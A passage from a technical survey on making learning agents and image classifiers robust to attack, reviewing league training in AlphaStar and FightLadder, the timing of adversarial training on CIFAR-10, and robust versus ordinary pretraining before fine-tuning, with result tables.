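The league also regularly stored copies of the main agents and held almost 900 frozen players by the end. Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

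When the league matched a learning agent against stored players, it favoured those that were harder for the agent to beat. It chose each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and a larger p favours the hardest opponents more strongly. Suppose p is 1 and an agent wins 50%, 90% and 100% of its games against three stored players. The weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the agent plays five-sixths of these games against the first player, one-sixth against the second and none against the third. Choosing uniformly would give a third of the games to a player the agent always beats. Among hundreds of players, it would also rarely select the few that use an uncommon but effective exploit.

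Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in smaller experiments with one map and one race. They rated the main agents by Elo and measured each league's exploitability by its "relative population performance". This is the league's expected result against another league when both use their best mixture of agents, so higher is better.

| Agents in the league | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
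|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters made the main agents stronger in ordinary play as well as harder to exploit. But the full league used four times as much hardware as the main agents alone, because each main agent had three exploiters, and each exploiter used as much hardware as a main agent.

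Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in a league of main agents only. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with difficult past opponents. But the self-play agent forgot more about how to beat its past versions, with an average win rate of 46% against the hardest one, compared with 71% for the mixture. Training only against past players avoided most of this forgetting but produced much weaker agents, at 1,143 with uniform choice and 1,273 when harder opponents were chosen more often. Human data mattered even more. Without it, the rating was 149, partly because imitation gives the agents a range of strategies they are unlikely to discover by trial and error.

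AlphaStar's finished agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official online system. This is weak evidence about exploitability, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly measure how well it would resist exploitation over repeated games. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher interviewed by Garisto (2019), thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

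Some indirect evidence suggests that the main agents became more robust. The main exploiters did worse against them over time, and the main agents improved against a separate set of agents trained on 17 chosen strategies. The league also contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, so the main agents were mostly improving rather than cycling through strategies.

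However, AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted from human-like play and had limited time, so they may have missed strategies as unnatural as lying down in front of a runner. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's league therefore probably left some weaknesses undiscovered.

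### Newer tests with freshly trained attackers

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether agents trained in a league can withstand a new attacker. They used the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. The population methods all started from an agent that had learned to fight the game's hardest built-in opponent. After training, they froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives separate results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

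| Training method | Training steps, millions (left / right) | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

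League training used about 14 times as many steps as training two agents against each other. It produced much stronger agents but barely changed how often a dedicated exploiter beat them. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using a well-timed low kick. The agents were far from superhuman, and the built-in opponent outperformed most of them, so a stronger league might do better. The test also leaves out how long each exploiter had to train, so a population could have slowed the attack, as in Laser Tag, without changing the final win rate.

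A population may not be the best way to avoid cycles. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested training methods on five games small enough to calculate the best possible attack exactly, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Across 7,000 training runs, neither PSRO nor a form of fictitious play outperformed carefully tuned self-play. The self-play methods rewarded agents for keeping their choices varied and limited how much each update could change the agents. In rock-paper-scissors, this would discourage an agent from switching completely from rock to paper and then to scissors.

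Rudolph and colleagues warn against generalising too far from their results. Four of the five games were similar, they tested only the original version of PSRO, and all the methods were still improving when training stopped. Cycles in small games may also be easier to prevent than the local equilibria that trap agents in large ones.

Researchers have since improved both approaches. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) chooses each new member of the population by how exploitable the whole population would be after adding it. This produced less exploitable populations than earlier versions of PSRO, with fewer rounds of training. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with similar self-play methods, using only about 5% more compute. Training 80 opponents takes far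 more compute than that, but the experiments used different games and did not compare the new method with a population.

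## Image classifiers: when to switch from ordinary to adversarial training

A small image classifier trains in hours, so researchers can repeat a run and change only the point at which attacked images replace ordinary ones. The Go and robot experiments did not include this comparison. Gupta and colleagues made it on CIFAR-10 with a method they call delayed adversarial training, in which the network trains first on ordinary images, then only on attacked images for the rest of the run.

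### Delaying the attacks within one run

An epoch is one pass through the training images. Before trying any delay, Gupta and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network common in this research, on attacked images for all 155 epochs. They tested this network on ten-step attacks saved from earlier epochs. It correctly classified 86.8% of unaltered images and 48.5% of images attacked using its final weights. Its accuracy on attacks from the initial epochs was close to 86.8%. Later attacks were more effective, with the sharpest change at epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped and the weights began to settle.

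Gupta and colleagues conclude that early attacks do little for robustness. This test alone can't establish that, because the network had trained on attacks of the same kind and may have learned to resist them. Their runs with different switching points are better evidence. Switching at any point they tried before epoch 100 gave better results than using attacks throughout, and robust accuracy rose very quickly after each switch. Switching after the learning rate had dropped gave worse results on both ordinary and attacked images.

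They also wrote a rule that switches automatically once the loss on ordinary images stops falling much from one epoch to the next. With this rule, the WideResNet took 7.8 hours to train, compared with 14.7 for full adversarial training and 2.2 for ordinary training. The delayed version reached 49.7% robust accuracy and 87.9% clean accuracy, each about one point higher than with full adversarial training.

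The average training times suggest that the switch happened near epoch 86. An ordinary epoch took about 51 seconds and an adversarial one about 341, so each epoch the switch was delayed saved about 290 seconds, and the total saving was 6.9 hours. This estimate fits the finding that the switch should come before epoch 100.

The delay made little difference to robustness on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, a ResNet-50 reached 15.2% robust accuracy either way. On handwritten digits, the two methods were within a point of each other at the attack strength used in training. But when the attacker could change each pixel by 20% more than in training, the delayed network still classified 62.2% of digits correctly, compared with 13.4% for the other network. The WideResNet did not benefit in this way against larger changes, so the benefit may be specific to the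 digits.

### Robust overfitting

Full adversarial training may do slightly worse in these comparisons because it goes on for too long. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes "robust overfitting", in which a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. In the paper's CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline.

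The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found that stopping Mądry and colleagues' original method when robustness peaked made it as robust as a newer method that researchers had considered a substantial improvement. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which slightly inflates the result, but not by enough to explain the gap in robustness between the peak and the end of training.

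A delayed run has fewer adversarial epochs, so it has less time to overfit. Gupta and colleagues also tested versions of both methods that stopped soon after the first learning-rate drop, once the loss on ordinary test images had levelled off. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with training times in brackets.

| Network | Full, all epochs | Delayed, all epochs | Full, stopped early | Delayed, stopped early |
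|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 48.5% (14.7 h) | 49.7% (7.8 h) | 49.2% (10.9 h) | 53.6% (4.1 h) |
| ResNet-50 | 41.0% (6.8 h) | 41.1% (3.7 h) | 42.3% (5.0 h) | 41.6% (1.8 h) |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% (2.5 h) | 40.4% (1.6 h) | 40.6% (1.9 h) | 41.1% (0.9 h) |

For ResNet-18, stopping early shrinks the advantage of the delay from 3.4 points to 0.5, so most of that advantage probably came from avoiding overfitting. For ResNet-50, the delayed run ends up slightly behind the full run. For the WideResNet, the advantage of the delay instead grows to 4.4 points. At the speeds worked out above, its delayed run stopped after only about 30 adversarial epochs, compared with about 115 for the full run. However, the stopping rule was based on ordinary images, so it may not have stopped the full run when it was most robust. Delaying adversarial training saved time on all three networks but did not consistently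 improve robustness.

### Fine-tuning a finished classifier

Gupta and colleagues warn against waiting until a classifier has fully converged on ordinary images before switching to attacked ones. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, did this and got good results. They trained a WideResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by five at epochs 60, 120 and 160. Then they trained it on attacked images for only ten epochs, using a new learning-rate schedule they call "slow start, fast decay". The rate starts low so that the network does not forget ordinary images, rises over the first few epochs so that it can learn the attacked ones, and then falls quickly to limit overfitting.

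The fine-tuned network reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Jeddi and colleagues list 87.25% and 45.84% for full adversarial training of a slightly deeper network. But Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network reached 56.8% robust accuracy, though under a ten-step attack, so fine-tuning probably beat a weak baseline.

The saving in time is also smaller for a developer who doesn't yet have a trained classifier. Jeddi and colleagues report 486 minutes for their method and 5,418 for full adversarial training, but they also report about 750 minutes for ordinary training of the same network on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10. The 486 minutes therefore almost certainly cover only the fine-tuning, so that figure applies to a developer who already has a trained classifier. Training a robust classifier from scratch with their method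 would take roughly 1,240 minutes, about a quarter of the time that full adversarial training takes.

On ImageNet, fine-tuning took 32 hours, compared with about 280 for full adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher (69.5% against 68.0%) and its robust accuracy slightly lower (43.0% against 45.0%). Starting from a network that had also been trained on about a billion extra images raised both accuracies by at least five points.

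Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, also start from a classifier trained on ordinary images, but they aim to keep all of its clean accuracy. They fine-tune on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, using an attack that concentrates on the pixels that most affect the prediction. They argue that robustness requires fine-tuning every layer, because a small change to the image grows as it passes through the network and every layer has to help suppress it. This differs from the common practice of fine-tuning only the last few layers to preserve what a network has learned. They report large gains in robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore start late and still change the network substantially, since fine-tuning can adjust every weight.

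### Does the learning rate explain the disagreement?

Both late switches came after the network had settled, but the learning rates that followed were different. Gupta and colleagues kept to the original schedule, in which the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 after epoch 100 and to 0.001 five epochs later. A network that switched to adversarial training after that could change very little in response to the attacks. Jeddi and colleagues raised the rate again for fine-tuning. They also changed the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), so the rates are not directly comparable.

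Li, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a better test, although for a different purpose, in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. They varied the number of ordinary epochs before the switch and used a form of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting. Their tests included AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than a single gradient-based attack.

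| Ordinary epochs first | Learning rate after switch | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step attack | Robust, AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 81.9% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 81.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 81.2% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 64% |
| 110 | 0.01 | 81.7% | 54.2% | 49.1% | 60% |
| 140 | 0.01 | 81.4% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 49% |
| 150 | 0.001 | 77.3% | 49.4% | 43.6% | 46% |
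| 160 | 0.001 | 78.3% | 49.6% | 43.2% | 42% |

Delaying the switch from epoch 110 to 140 removes 30 adversarial epochs and lowers robustness under AutoAttack by 1.9 points. Delaying it from 140 to 150 removes only ten more but lowers robustness by a further 3.6 points, and delaying it another ten epochs makes almost no difference. The number of adversarial epochs therefore cannot be the only factor, or robustness would decline steadily down the table. The 3.6-point drop comes exactly where the learning rate falls to 0.001.

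The network that switched at epoch 140 had only ten adversarial epochs at the higher learning rate of 0.01, yet it kept most of its robustness. Jeddi and colleagues also fine-tuned for ten epochs. This also helps explain Gupta and colleagues' result, since their schedule left only five epochs at 0.01. The learning rate therefore seems to account for most of the disagreement, and a converged classifier can still become robust if the rate is high enough to change its weights substantially. A cleaner test would train copies of one converged classifier for the same number of adversarial epochs at several learning rates.

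Li and colleagues chose their switching points by tracking the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how a training update on one image changes the network's outputs on others. The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, stayed almost still until epoch 100, and changed again once the learning rate dropped. Ordinary and adversarial training led to similar kernels in the first stage and very different ones in the last. This suggests that networks learn much the same thing in the early epochs with or without attacks, so developers can use ordinary training then, which takes less compute. However, kernels calculated on attacked images did differ between training methods.

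Training on attacks from the start still had a small advantage. With overfitting under control, it produced the most robust network, which scored 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack than the one that switched at epoch 90. Under the 20-step attack, the difference was only half as large. Gupta and colleagues used similar gradient-based attacks with up to 100 steps, and Jeddi and colleagues used 20, so both may have missed a small loss of robustness from switching late. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and the best time to switch could be different for larger images or networks.

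### Starting with weaker attacks

Another option is to increase the strength of the attacks gradually. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) starts with ordinary images, then moves to one-step attacks, two-step attacks and so on, up to seven steps for CIFAR-10. Training moves to the next stage when the network's accuracy on held-out attacked images has not improved for ten epochs.

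As the network trained on stronger attacks, it tended to lose its resistance to weaker ones. On photographs of house numbers, one network withstood almost every six-step attack after training on seven-step attacks, but fewer than 10% of them after training on nine-step attacks. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed attacks of every strength covered so far into each batch. They also rounded each input pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, leaving the attacker fewer distinct images to choose from. The complete method reached 69.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.18% for ordinary adversarial training of the same network.

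Most of this gain depended on combining the curriculum with mixing and rounding. When Cai and colleagues used the curriculum alone, robust accuracy was 41.40%, lower than with full-strength attacks from the start. The curriculum with mixing but no rounding scored 73.05% against attacks of up to seven steps, but only 1.20% when the tests included stronger attacks. Adding rounding raised accuracy on those harder tests to 69.27%.

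Rounding can interfere with the gradients that an attack follows without making the network more robust, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was used as the only defence. Their result is also suspiciously high for its time, since the best CIFAR-10 classifiers did not pass 70% until 2023, with far more training data. The result is therefore weak evidence that a gradual start improves robustness.

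A gradual start may still be useful for other reasons. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that curriculum methods improve clean accuracy and shorten training, since weak attacks take fewer steps to compute. Zhang and colleagues object that the developer has to decide by trial and error when to make the attacks harder. Their method avoids this by ending the search for an attack soon after the network misclassifies the image.

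### How the most robust classifiers train today

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are trained on attacked images from the start. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a very large WideResNet with ten-step attacks throughout. The loss function compares the network's outputs on the ordinary and attacked versions of each image, so the network learns from both. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

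Much of the improvement came from scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues added synthetic ones from image generators and trained on 500 million samples. The network saw each synthetic image only once or twice, so robust overfitting was probably less of a problem than with 200 passes through the same small set. They did not try a delayed start at this scale, so their result does not show that the early attacks are necessary.

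They calculate that each adversarial update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A simple count of passes gives eleven times. If a forward pass takes one unit, a backward pass takes about two, so an ordinary update takes three. Each attack step takes only two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Ten attack steps and one pass over the ordinary image take 21 units, and the final update on the ordinary and adversarial images takes six more, which makes 27. Measured training time usually increases by less. It increased by a factor of 6.7 for the WideResNet of Gupta and colleagues, and by a factor of 3.6 per epoch for the ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues.

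More compute alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network and dataset become. They estimate that people would do about as well, because some attacks change a small image so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. This human estimate comes from only three people, all on the research team. Even reaching about 90% with current methods would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

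The current record comes from modifying this network after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) froze the network's weights and measured the average value of each internal channel over the training images. When a value is close to its channel's average, the method replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed clean accuracy. However, the replacement leaves no gradient for an attack to follow near the average, so part of the gain may disappear against an attack designed to account for this.

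*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones and found that even the most robust had 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Across the models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points. Delaying the attacks does not remove this loss in accuracy. Bunzel lists 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet of the size that Gupta and colleagues used, about eight points more than their delayed version reached.

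## Image models: robust and ordinary pretraining before fine-tuning

For a small task, developers usually take an image model already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own data, for example photographs of 200 bird species. They can therefore introduce attacked images at either stage. In adversarial pretraining, the model trains on them while it learns general features, and the robustness it gains must carry over to the new task. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer adds robustness afterwards, often to a model that was never trained on attacked images. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all widely used public models come from ordinary pretraining, so most developers can add robustness only during fine-tuning.

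### Ordinary fine-tuning after robust pretraining

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested which layers make a network robust. They took adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, divided each into 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few blocks to random values and retrained only those on ordinary images. Robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained the last block or two, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more. Robustness in these networks therefore seems to come mainly from the features that the earlier layers compute, rather than from the last layers, which use those features to classify the image.

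This suggests that a robust network can be reused with little compute by freezing every layer except the last and training that layer on ordinary images from the new task. Shafahi and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 that had been trained adversarially on ImageNet and classified about 27% of ImageNet images correctly under attack. With a new last layer for CIFAR-10, it reached 88.3% clean accuracy and 22.7% robust accuracy. An ordinary ImageNet network given the same treatment reached 90.5% clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy. Most of the robustness therefore carried over, and clean accuracy was only about two points lower. But a network of the same design trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, more than twice as much.

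Robustness carried over better between similar tasks. A network adversarially trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes had 25.2% robust accuracy when its new last layer covered the same classes, but only 15.9% when it covered the other half. With few images per class, freezing the features gave the best balance of clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning made the network more robust, though it took three times as long.

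Freezing the features limits what the network can learn about the new task, so developers often fine-tune every layer. Doing this with only ordinary images removes the protection. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned three adversarially pretrained networks this way, and all three ended with 0% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning can similarly remove a language model's refusals.

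Shafahi and colleagues found a compromise. They fine-tuned every layer on ordinary images but added a penalty to the loss:

loss on the new task + λ × distance between the network's current features and its original robust features

The number λ sets how strongly training keeps the features from changing. The table shows the results of transferring a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10.

| Penalty (λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
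|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| features frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

A penalty of 0.005 kept the frozen network's robustness and raised clean accuracy by seven points. Robustness from pretraining can therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning, but only if the developer knows about it and protects it.

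One of their checks also shows how easily a weak attack can make a network look robust. They placed five extra layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet network, which then appeared to withstand a standard gradient attack on 6.6% of images. The network had become so confident that the gradient of the attack's loss function was almost zero. An attack with a different loss function reduced robust accuracy to zero. The networks built on robust features withstood both attacks.

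### Adversarial fine-tuning after robust pretraining

A developer with enough resources may use attacked images in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially pretrained a WideResNet on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels across, then fine-tuned every layer on attacked CIFAR images for five epochs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch, and clean accuracy was about 87% with both methods. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 24.3% from scratch. Fine-tuning only the last layer on attacked images still slightly outperformed training from scratch, with robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100.

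The gain does not seem to come from seeing similar objects during pretraining. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, a smaller network lost only about one point of robust accuracy. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, reduced the headline robust accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

The 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 is hard to credit to early adversarial training alone. The pretrained network had much more adversarial training in total, since it also trained on attacked versions of a far larger dataset. The baseline had also probably overfitted, since it classified every attacked training image correctly but fewer than half of the attacked test images. Rice and colleagues later trained a network from scratch, stopped early, and came within a point of the pretrained network's 57.4%, although they used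 a different network and fewer attack steps. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the short fine-tuning schedule.

Chen and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it also includes ordinary pretraining. Their networks first learned to solve puzzles made from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, such as identifying how far an image had been rotated, and then learned to classify the same images. The table shows the results for the rotation puzzle. Partial fine-tuning froze the pretrained layers and trained only the later ones.

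| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fine-tuning epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | full, adversarial | 84.7% | 47.2% | 99 |
| ordinary | full, ordinary | 95.5% | 0.0% | 92 |
| ordinary | full, adversarial | 86.7% | 51.0% | 45 |
| adversarial | partial, ordinary | 86.8% | 18.2% | 99 |
| adversarial | partial, adversarial | 82.3% | 45.1% | 47 |
| adversarial | full, ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 92 |
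| adversarial | full, adversarial | 85.7% | 50.4% | 46 |

Adversarial fine-tuning accounts for most of the robustness. When it updates every layer, adversarial pretraining adds nothing over ordinary pretraining in this table. With the other two puzzles, adversarial pretraining was 0.6 points ahead in one case and 1.3 points behind in the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining helps mainly by halving the number of fine-tuning epochs, but ordinary pretraining saved almost as many.

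This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues, who report that pretraining without attacks did not give substantial robustness. As with the late switches on CIFAR-10, the learning rate may explain much of the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs at a rate of 0.001, while Chen and colleagues started at 0.1 and trained for up to 100 epochs. The two experiments also used different pretraining data, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

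Robust pretraining may help even when nobody attacks the finished model. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compares robust and ordinary ImageNet networks as starting points for 12 classification tasks and for finding and outlining objects in images. The robust networks consistently did as well or better, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. In tests where they retrained only the last layer, Shafahi and colleagues instead found that robust networks were less accurate on unattacked images.

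### Adding robustness to an ordinary pretrained network

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Many practical tasks have far fewer, and the network's starting weights matter more for them. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on small datasets of everyday objects (Caltech-256), birds and dog breeds. They compared three starting points: random weights, ordinary ImageNet pretraining and adversarial ImageNet pretraining. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels (8/255).

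| Starting point | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

Robust pretraining gave a clear advantage of six to nine points in robust accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but their conclusion that it is "indispensable to downstream robustness" is too strong. On images of birds and dogs, ordinary pretraining alone supplied more than half of the improvement over random weights.

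Ngnawé and colleagues challenged the claim using six networks with ordinary pretraining and five datasets, the three above plus cars and aircraft. The networks included convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and transformers, such as ViT and Swin. Two of the six were pretrained on images paired with captions, using CLIP.

They first confirmed that the usual method, which applies attacks at full strength from the first epoch, often fails on such networks. Even attacks of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the drop was at least 10 points, and some networks were barely better than guessing. Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer, because the network fails to use what it learned in pretraining.

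The training curves suggest that early attacks distort useful features before the network has learned to apply them to the new task, leaving little time to recover. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. Over 50 epochs under attacks of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on cars and beyond epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays went with worse final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

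Their remedy is to raise the attack strength gradually. If ε is the final strength and t the epoch, the strength during training is:

- 0 before epoch 12
- ε × (t − 12) / 25 from epoch 12 to epoch 37
- ε from epoch 37 to the end

When the final attack strength is 4/255, the network trains on ordinary images for the first 12 epochs. The amount by which the attack can change each pixel then rises linearly, reaching 4 × 10/25 = 1.6 brightness levels at epoch 22 and staying at the full 4 from epoch 37. Ngnawé and colleagues chose these epochs using Swin on the aircraft dataset, the worst failure they had seen in the two networks they examined first. Ordinary fine-tuning of Swin on that dataset had reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11.

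When trained with attacks of 4/255 throughout, Swin classified only 7.7% of aircraft correctly without an attack and 4.8% under one. With the schedule, it reached 73.8% and 32.0%. Most of this gain comes from learning to recognise aircraft at all, since an attack still overturned 57% of the scheduled network's correct answers, compared with 38% for the network trained at full strength.

On dog breeds, the schedule raised ViT's clean accuracy from 56.4% to 70.7% but lowered its robust accuracy from 20.0% to 15.7%. Full-strength training had already worked fairly well on this task, so the schedule mainly reduced the time the network spent on strong attacks. All four networks without caption-based pretraining lost robust accuracy on dogs. The schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, and robust accuracy in 21. At 8/255, where full-strength training almost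 always failed, it improved robust accuracy in 28 of the 30.

Ngnawé and colleagues also report expected robustness, the average accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to the maximum. By this measure, ViT on dogs improved from 36.9% to 41.6%. The average is useful if attacks vary in strength, but an attacker who can choose will normally use the maximum, and against that attacker the scheduled network is worse.

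When Ngnawé and colleagues switched straight from ordinary images to full-strength attacks, accuracy collapsed and did not recover unless the switch came very early. An abrupt switch had worked well for Gupta and colleagues within a single run on CIFAR-10. Ngnawé's bird dataset has only about 30 training images per class, which may explain the difference, but neither experiment tested this. Choosing a random attack strength for each epoch also often failed, because strong attacks could still come early. Increasing the strength steadily from the first epoch to the last worked nearly as well as the full schedule.

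### How much of the gap remains

Robust pretraining still has an advantage after this improvement. Ngnawé and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on adversarially pretrained networks, which allows a comparison of ordinary and robust ConvNeXt models. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Starting network | Attack strength in fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
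|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | constant | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | gradual | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt, robust | constant | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, ordinary | constant | 3.1% / 2.5% | 61.8% / 42.1% | 2.8% / 1.6% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, ordinary | gradual | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |

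The gradual schedule closed the gap in clean accuracy between the first two types of ConvNeXt, but the robust version stayed ahead under attack by 24 points on aircraft, 11 on cars and 6 on Caltech-256. On cars, however, the CLIP version became more robust than any of the adversarially pretrained networks, although it had not been trained against attacks before fine-tuning. Caption-based pretraining may have given it unusually good features for cars. It scored only 1.6% when fine-tuned with constant-strength attacks, so testing that method alone would have suggested that the network could not become robust.

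The schedule's benefit also depends on how well the constant-strength baseline works. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with attacks of 8/255, Liu and colleagues report 53.3% clean accuracy on birds, while Ngnawé and colleagues report 30.9% with constant attacks and 59.5% with the schedule. Clean accuracy does not depend on the test attack, so the gap between the two baselines must come from differences in training or starting weights. Robust accuracy is harder to compare because the test attacks differed, but Liu and colleagues' network reached 19.7%, well above the scheduled network's 8.7%. Better settings for constant-strength training might therefore achieve part of what the schedule does.

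Many networks rescale the values inside each layer using averages taken over the training images. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning does not make full use of robust networks, and their method, TWINS, uses two copies of the network that share all other weights. Half of each batch runs through a copy that keeps the averages from robust pretraining, and the other half runs through a copy that uses averages from the new task. TWINS raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points on average.

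Some late methods keep an ordinary network and add protection around it. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a separate network that cleans up each image before the pretrained model receives it. They prove that even after accurate reconstruction, the small errors that remain can fool an ordinary classifier. Their cleaning network therefore also learns to produce similar internal features for an image and its attacked version.

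*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combines two adversarially fine-tuned networks with one trained only on ordinary images, and uses each network's confidence to choose among them. An earlier method that fine-tuned a single network raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. The combination kept average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 0.3 points of the undefended baseline when the networks had also been pretrained on CIFAR-10. However, the attackers build their images from the public pretrained network. An adaptive attack on all three networks and the rule that combines them would be a harder test.

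### Image-text encoders

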